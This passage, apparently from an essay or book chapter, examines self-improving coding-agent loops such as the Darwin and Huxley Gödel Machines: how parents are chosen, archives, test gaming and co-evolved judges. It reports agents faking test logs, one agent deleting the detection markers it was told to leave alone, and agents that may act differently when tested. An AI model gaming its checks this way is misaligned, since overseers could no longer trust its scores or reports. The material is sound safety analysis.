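Spector and colleagues measured the number of edits needed to turn each parent program into its child. In an ordinary run, the number stayed below about 200. In a successful autoconstructive run with AutoDoG, half the children were fewer than 20 edits from their parents, but others were nearly 2,500 away, and distinct groups of programs seemed to be using different methods.

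The family that solved the problem began with a random program, which AutoDoG added in generation 91 because another program had failed the test for variety. The random program's descendants displaced the other groups. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from one run of each kind, and did not know which features of AutoDoG made it succeed.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

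The question came up again with systems built on language models. Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that a better coder would also be a better generator. Wenyi Wang, who had devised the four-program model, tested this assumption as part of a larger team. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's coding score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do.

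Three systems that let coding agents edit their own code differ in how they choose which agent to build on. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always builds on the highest scorer so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers with few offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine bases its choice on an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

After each run, the researchers found the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how strongly these scores correlated with the numbers the system had used to choose parents. The table gives these correlations, weighted by the number of test results behind each prediction, and the final scores. Each system could make up to 800 attempts at benchmark tasks.

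| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SWE-bench subset | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, Polyglot | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Final score, SWE-bench subset (start: 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench subset | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

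The ideal measure would be the average score of the best agent in the clade by the end of the run. Wang, Piękos and colleagues proved that a system with access to this value could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. The proof applies to a simplified setting in which proofs use no resources, every change uses the same amount and only the final agent matters. Like the ideal score in the four-program model, the value is unavailable in practice because it depends on agents that do not exist yet.

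The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by adding up all the successes in the clade so far and dividing by the number of attempts. Here is an invented example with two agents that have two children each:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Agent Y | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

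X has the better score of its own, but Y has the better clade score. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve centred close to the clade's success rate and narrower when there are more results. It then builds on the agent with the highest number. X would beat Y about once in 80 draws, while a new agent with no results would beat Y nearly half the time. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, gives a chance to agents whose success rates are still uncertain. The curves get narrower as the budget runs out, so the system takes fewer risks.

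A plain average over the clade would penalise an agent that had one very good child and several bad ones. To reduce this effect, the system also uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to test next, so promising agents get more tests and count for more in the average.

The system creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of 14 or 15 tests each. A 50% success rate measured on 15 tests has a standard error of 13 percentage points, while the same rate measured on a clade with 180 tests has a standard error of less than 4.

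Luck may also explain part of the mismatch. An agent's score from a few tests is mostly luck, so it may predict its descendants' scores badly even if good coders are good at improving themselves. Adding up the clade's results reduces the effect of luck. Descendants also share much of their code, so one branch of a family can predict another because both inherited the same coding skill. The correlations therefore support using the clade measure as a guide, but they do not show that the ability to improve programs is separate from coding skill.

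The comparison also gives the clade measure an advantage, because it can use the results of some descendants to predict others. The researchers excluded the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant, so they could test the measure only on agents with at least one other branch. For a candidate that has not written anything yet, the clade measure depends only on the candidate's own score. Without the weighting, its lead on the SWE-bench subset was small, at 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although its figure on Polyglot was higher, at 0.87.

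The Huxley-Gödel Machine finished about two tasks ahead of the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. Its saving in processor time was much larger, but some of that came from running tests and edits in parallel without waiting for each other.

A longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the run had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about the same as the 39.6% of SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people. Liu and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents in the Mendel Gödel Machine, so that system's higher scores came from its other changes.

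The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses its final agent using a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, one that the true rate very probably exceeds. An agent that has solved 9 of 10 tasks has a 99% chance of a true success rate above 53%. For an agent that has solved 45 of 60, that threshold is about 60%, so the machine chooses the second agent. This caution helped because easy tasks finished first, and many agents solved their first ten tasks and then did much worse.

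### Comparing generators directly

A builder can have two generators write programs from the same starting point instead of inferring a program's writing ability from scores. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes several such tests. In one, the developers of AIDE² compared an agent their system had discovered with one engineered by people, using each as the generator in three runs. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

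It can take many candidates to show that a Challenger is better than the seed. Suppose the seed beats the record with one candidate in 1,000 and a Challenger does so with one in 500. If each prints 10,000 candidates, we expect 10 successes for the seed and 20 for the Challenger, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the gap could plausibly be luck. With 40,000 candidates each, the expected difference is 40 and its standard deviation is about 11, which is usually enough. Random code runs fast enough for this, but testing that many agents would take far too much computing time if each needed minutes or hours per task.

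Averaging the scores of all the candidates requires fewer candidates. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses this average in an experiment that added a learned predictor of improvement to Hyperagents, the system whose agents can also edit how they propose changes. In a typical run with the predictor, descendants solved an average of 29.5% of ten preliminary tasks over 40 generations, up from 17.0% without it. The share of generations good enough for a full evaluation rose from 5% to 45%.

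The average can pick the wrong generator, however, because the loop keeps only the best candidate. Suppose a steady generator writes programs that score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and a more erratic one averages 45 with a standard deviation of 5. If scores follow the normal distribution, these are the expected best scores:

| Candidates printed | Steady generator | Erratic generator |
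|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| 1,000 | 56.5 | 61.2 |

The steady generator is slightly better for printing ten candidates, but the erratic one is much better for printing a thousand. A builder should therefore compare generators on about as many candidates as each will print in the loop.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents as parents more broadly, using 16 agents that four methods had evolved. The agents were in four groups of four, with two groups working on banking tasks and two on command-line tasks. The researchers used the same procedure to make three children from each agent, then measured how much the children improved on their parent.

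The highest scorer was not the best parent in any of the four groups. On the banking tasks, the evolution methods' rules for choosing parents, which mostly rely on scores, picked the best parent 17.5% of the time in one group and 8.8% in the other, compared with 25% for random choice. On the command-line tasks, they picked it 59.5% and 55.7% of the time.

This is good evidence that scores can mislead, but weak evidence that they do worse than chance. If the highest scorer had been no more likely than the others to be the best parent, there would still have been a 32% chance that it was not the best in any of the four groups. Measuring how far children exceed their parent's score also works against high scorers, because a lucky score is harder to beat. For the loop, the children's own scores matter more.

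### One champion or an archive

The 2007 loop and SICA each keep one generator at a time. This is simple and gives the current generator all the running time, but promoting a single bad program can trap the loop, as promoting D did in the four-program example.

Keeping an archive of earlier generators lets the loop escape when it gets stuck. If it is stuck with D but has kept C, it can choose between them at random. It then uses C half the time, and C prints A a quarter of the time, so A appears on average at least once in eight tries. If D or C prints B first, B joins the archive and the wait for A gets even shorter.

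Most experiments support keeping an archive of earlier versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine lost most of its gain on SWE-bench without one. Zhou also kept several versions of each scaffold, along with the model's reasons for keeping them, so that later rounds could return to failed or unexplored branches.

A total score also doesn't show which tasks a new champion can no longer solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, all 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that the original agent never solved in eight attempts, and failed others that the original had solved. One gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10. An archive preserves the programs that can still solve the lost tasks.

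Stricter rules for entering the archive can exclude the best agent. The researchers replayed the methods' decisions with a rule that admitted a new agent only if it raised the average score and did little damage on individual tasks. The original rules had kept the best available agent in 15 of 16 cases. The stricter rule did so in only six, partly because it kept fewer agents overall.

However, a method can perform well without keeping every new agent. The same researchers built one that chooses the highest scorer as parent, breaking ties by how much each candidate has damaged earlier abilities. It admits a new agent only if the agent scores higher than its parent or matches it at lower cost. This method had the highest average success rate in all four settings, 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points above the next best. It also diagnosed failures more carefully and made more coherent edits, which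 may have mattered more than the choice of parent.

An archive takes running time away from the champion. If ten generators share the time equally, the champion gets a tenth of it. A builder can limit the loss by giving the champion half the time and dividing the rest among the others. The champion then takes at most twice as long as it would alone.

A loop that starts from random symbols should always give the seed a share of the time. The seed is the worst generator in most respects, but it can print any program of the permitted length, while a promoted generator may be able to print only a few. If the seed keeps a quarter of the time, the loop will need at most about four times as long as plain random search, even if every promotion is a mistake. AutoDoG's random replacements provided a similar supply of new programs, and one of these replacements was the ancestor of the solution in the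 successful run that the researchers examined.

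## Telling a more intelligent program from one that has learned the test

Retesting shows whether a record score was lucky, but not whether the program has the ability the builder wanted to measure. The blogger warned in 2007 that too simple a test would lead to a program that could solve only that test. Test gaming means raising the score without gaining the ability behind it. A program can do this by fitting the particular problems in the test, exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule, or interfering with the scorer.

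Suppose the builder of the toy test mistakenly counts an answer as right if the correct digit appears anywhere in the output, not just at the end. The program 213, which prints 0 1 2 3 over and over, then gets full marks on any set of sequences. Eleven of the 256 four-symbol programs also print every digit, so random search needs about 23 draws to find one, compared with about 85 to find a program that adds one.

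The other two kinds of gaming need a larger machine. One program might store the answers to the twenty sequences, and another might write to the memory where the scorer keeps its results. The table gives invented scores out of 20. Each of the last three columns shows the scores after one change to the original test.

| What the program does | Original test | New sequences | Only the last digit counts | Scorer out of reach |
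|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts well | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Stores the twenty answers | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Prints every digit | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Overwrites its own score | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Each kind of gaming shows up in only one column, so no single extra test detects them all. The program that really predicts has the lowest score on the original test, so the loop would promote any of the others ahead of it.

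### Fitting the problems

The program in *AutoML-Zero* that contained one teacher's weights is an extreme case of fitting. A loop can also collect the answers to a fixed test one at a time, because each stored answer adds a point to the score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine may show a milder form of this. Its best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark of 225, which includes those 50. If the agent did equally well on the 50 both times, it solved about 29% of the other 175. The seed scored about 14% on both the 50 tasks and the full benchmark, so the 50 were no easier to begin with. The best agent therefore gained 24 points on the tasks used for selection and about 14 on the rest.

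A later system had almost the same gap. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, an agent that scored 38% on its 50 selection tasks scored 31.1% on the full benchmark. Luck probably explains part of both gaps. Testing on new tasks removes the effects of both luck and fitting to the selection tasks, but it doesn't show how large each effect was.

### Flaws in the scoring

People who evolve programs and simulated creatures have known about scoring flaws for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for stories of unexpected results and published 32 of the 90 they received in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Some describe scores that rewarded something other than what the researcher meant to reward, and others describe bugs that evolution exploited before anyone knew about them.

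A natural way to score a walking robot is by the distance it covers before it falls, but this also rewards a tall robot for toppling forward. Most researchers had treated such results as a nuisance, fixed the problem and rerun the experiment, so few cases had been published. The collection shows that scoring flaws turn up in many kinds of experiment, but not how often.

*SpecBench* (2026) includes figures from an earlier version of the study. Agents built on three leading models repeatedly improved pieces of code using visible tests, while the researchers kept more realistic tests hidden. In 73.8% of the attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips, the visible score rose but the hidden one did not. The same happened in 46.8% of the attempts on a set of algorithm problems. These figures include both fitting to the visible tests and exploiting flaws in the scoring. The agents also started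 with extensive knowledge of programming and tests.

How testers score cheating can determine the result. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, reports that METR estimated the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

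### Interfering with the scorer

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes falsely reported that it had run tests. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write out a command and its result without running anything. In one example, it listed six database tests and reported that all had passed. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

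This mainly misled the agent itself, though Sakana AI describes it as hacking the reward. The benchmark score came from hidden tests that did not depend on the log, so a false log would not raise it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem, which led to a much clearer case. They ran the system with a new score, from 0 to 2, for avoiding invented tool use on three tasks. The agent's code added special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool without using one.

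Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with real countermeasures, such as deleting invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. It had cheated by removing the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. A loop that selected agents by score would have promoted the second agent.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the AI agents behind a serious security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

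### Checks on a claimed improvement

The best evidence of a general improvement comes from a held-out test of a different kind. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, where a repair may involve several files, and tested it on Polyglot, where the agent mostly writes one file from scratch. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, about twice the seed's 14.2% and nearly as many as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved much less over the seed when tested on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with 20.0%.

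The SWE-bench run apparently found improvements that help with programming in general, while most of what the Polyglot run found helped only on Polyglot. The two runs also used different models to solve the tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result is much evidence about ability outside programming.

A held-out test loses its value if the builder keeps using it to choose between runs, because it then becomes part of the selection. If the seed is a language model, a public test may already be in its training data, as Zhang and colleagues thought was probably the case with SWE-bench. A program that exploits a fault in the scorer will also pass a held-out test that uses the same scorer.

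Fresh problems in every round stop candidates from collecting answers, but a program can still learn the patterns of whatever generates the problems. For example, a builder might generate sequences with three-symbol toy programs. Only 64 such programs exist, so a candidate can do well by storing what each one prints.

Fresh problems can also make comparisons less fair. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws tasks at random for each agent, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* points out that some agents then score high only because they drew easy tasks. The paper's own system gives every agent the same 50 tasks, which removes this luck, but agents can still be fitted to those tasks. A builder can write new problems for each round and give the same ones to the current generator and every candidate.

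The scorer should run where no candidate can change its code, memory or records. Zhang and colleagues hid their detection code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when it was visible. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the markers, so a scorer has to collect its own evidence, for example by recording each use of a tool from outside the agent. An isolated scorer with the wrong rule will still give full marks to 213.

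Reading the winning code can reveal all three kinds of gaming. Sakana AI found the missing markers because the system had kept a record of every change. For this check, a loop needs to save only the programs it promotes, which are usually few.

Short programs and small edits to human-written code are the easiest to check. Code that rewrites itself as it runs, as BFF programs do, is much harder to follow, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of a billion network weights. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex for people to understand. A reader can also miss a flaw in the scoring if the winning program exploits it in a way that looks sensible.

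Finally, a judge should ask for a random-search control with the same budget. It shows whether the loop did anything useful and can also expose a bad test. If random search gets full marks in 23 draws, the builder should check the scorer before crediting the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine's published comparisons do not include such a control, since the versions without self-improvement or without an archive also used trained models. Beating random search does not prove intelligence, however, because the loop may only be better at gaming the test.

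### Changing the test as the programs improve

A fixed test becomes less useful as programs approach its maximum score or learn its weaknesses. The blogger hoped to evolve the test together with the programs, an approach called co-evolution. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with language-model agents. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

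In the simplest experiment, people planned the changes to the test in advance. It reused the robot task from Hyperagents, in which agents practise on walking and are finally tested on jumping. Obstacles were added to some of the later walking trials. The robots' average height in the jumping test was 0.365 metres with this change and 0.306 metres without it. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five runs without them. These results are encouraging, but five runs of each kind is a small sample.

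Papers and proofs are harder to score automatically, so the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses AI judges and evolves those as well:

1. One judge stays fixed for a period and scores all the agents' work.
2. Other judges compete on a fixed set of examples that people have already marked, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. This set is the anchor.
3. At the end of the period, a new judge takes over only if it has a higher score on the anchor, using a cautious estimate.
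4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because marks from two different judges are not comparable.

In a version with a fixed reviewer, the paper writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted, although the reviewer was only 78% accurate on real papers. Replacing the reviewer seemed to help. Iacob and colleagues gave papers by the finished writers to four AI reviewers, which accepted an average of 38.8% of those from the new system and 21.8% of those from a fixed-reviewer search with about the same computing budget. Without the one reviewer that came from the new system, the averages are about 42% and 26%, so the lead does not depend on that reviewer. No human reviewers read the papers.

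The reviewers were also biased toward AI-written papers, and the anchor had not removed this bias. The reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human ones. Somebody had to notice the bias and write a score to correct it. The new system collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted, and scored later reviewers higher for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted about 30% of each kind. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer.

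In coding, real tests were available, and the evolved reviewer only added to them. The resulting agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) on DeepSWE, a set of long programming problems. The agent from the search without a co-evolved reviewer solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks.

Better reviewing can hardly explain even that lead. The system replaced its reviewer three times before it wrote the winning agent, but every reviewer up to then accepted most of the patches that failed the real tests. Only the last reviewer, which took over much later, distinguished good patches from bad ones reasonably often. The lead may have come from changes to code that the winning agent shared with the reviewers, or just from luck.

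#### When the programs and the test drift together

As programs and their judge co-evolve, they can come to agree with each other while both move away from what people wanted. The scores keep rising, and nothing inside the loop reveals the problem. Contest results can also hide a lack of progress. In Hibbard's game between a predictor and an evader, each side may win half the rounds whether both are improving, getting worse or cycling through the same strategies. A builder can save earlier opponents and test new players against them, but also needs some problems that never change.

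The proof-writing experiment shows how hard drift can be to recognise. The system evolved a prover, which writes proofs, together with a grader. Iacob and colleagues used 20 problems to compare the prover with one that people had designed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the share of proofs that received full marks.

| Grader | Prover designed by people | Co-evolved prover |
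|---|---|---|
| Existing automatic grader | 55% | 40% |
| Grader from the comparison system | 55% | 45% |
| Co-evolved grader | 55% | 60% |

The co-evolved prover scored higher than the human design only when the grader that had evolved alongside it was included. The average mark from all three graders was 4.33 out of 7 for the co-evolved prover and 4.07 for the human design, but without that grader the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. This could be drift, or the co-evolved grader could be better at recognising correct proofs, since it agreed best with human marks on the anchor. Human marks for these 20 problems would help decide between these explanations.

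The anchor limits how far a judge can drift. If every judge's measured accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy on the anchor, the judge with the highest measured accuracy can be at most 2*η* less accurate than the one it replaces. The worst case occurs when the new judge is overrated by *η* and the old one is underrated by *η*.

If anchor scores are measured exactly, each new program must get at least one more anchor example right than the program it replaces, so an anchor of 100 examples allows at most 100 replacements.

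Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a poor anchor lets the judges drift, and that even a good one confines them to the judgements it already contains. This is less of a problem for a loop that predicts sequences, because a computer can work out the right answers and produce as large an anchor as the builder wants.

### Goals that nobody chose

Even a test that nobody can game measures only what a program can do. The 2007 loop selects programs by score and doesn't specify a goal for them. The toy copier has no goals in any useful sense, but a program that plans well must have goals to plan towards, and those will be whatever goals happened to score well.

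Programs with different aims can get the same score. One program may pursue the goal given in each puzzle's rules. Another may pursue a high score, and a third may want something unrelated and solve puzzles because that leads to promotion. All three solve the puzzles and differ only after the test. Suppose one in ten of the programs able to reach a certain score has aims that people would accept. If aims don't affect the score, the winner has a one in ten chance of having acceptable aims. A harder test would select a more capable winner but wouldn't improve those odds.

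Selection by score can also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure, sometimes for the better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents selected by a numerical grade. On 38 held-out combinations of task and setting, later agents in the line cheated less often than earlier ones, although selection by grade might have been expected to encourage cheating. The paper does not identify which code changes were responsible, so a builder cannot count on the same result.

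Evidence from other trained agents is less reassuring. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power. These agents had learned from human text, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of programs grown from random symbols.

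Early writers on seed AI wanted to settle the question of goals at the start. Old versions of a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, required a seed AI to preserve its goals as it became more intelligent. The Alignment Forum version adds that it must understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own code. The early writers argued that an AI with a friendly goal would reject any change it expected to alter that goal, because the change would be bad by its current standards. They concluded that an AI that could predict well enough would stay safe indefinitely.

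The 2007 loop does not meet these conditions. Its seed prints noise and has no friendly goal to preserve. Its early generators understand nothing about their own code, and the promotion rule determines what comes next, not the generator. If a later generator learned to preserve its goals, it would preserve whatever goals it happened to have, which could make bad ones permanent.

A supporter of the loop can reply that a builder could also test behaviour, checking whether a program reports its results honestly or stops when told, and refusing to promote any that fails. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that self-improving systems could work on safety if their scores included it. Their experiment with invented tool use partly supports this, since one agent did reduce the problem. But the agent with the perfect score had cheated, so programs can game a test of behaviour just as they can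 any other test.

Such a test also has to screen a very large number of candidates. Suppose 1% of capable candidates have acceptable aims and always pass, while each of the others has a 1% chance of passing. Among 10,000 capable candidates, 100 good ones and, on average, 99 bad ones would pass. The builder would therefore end up with a bad one about half the time, even though the test stops 99% of them.

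Passing many trials does not rule out rare failures. If a program behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble later use. A program that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, and testing a program without network access gives the builder little evidence about what it would do with access.
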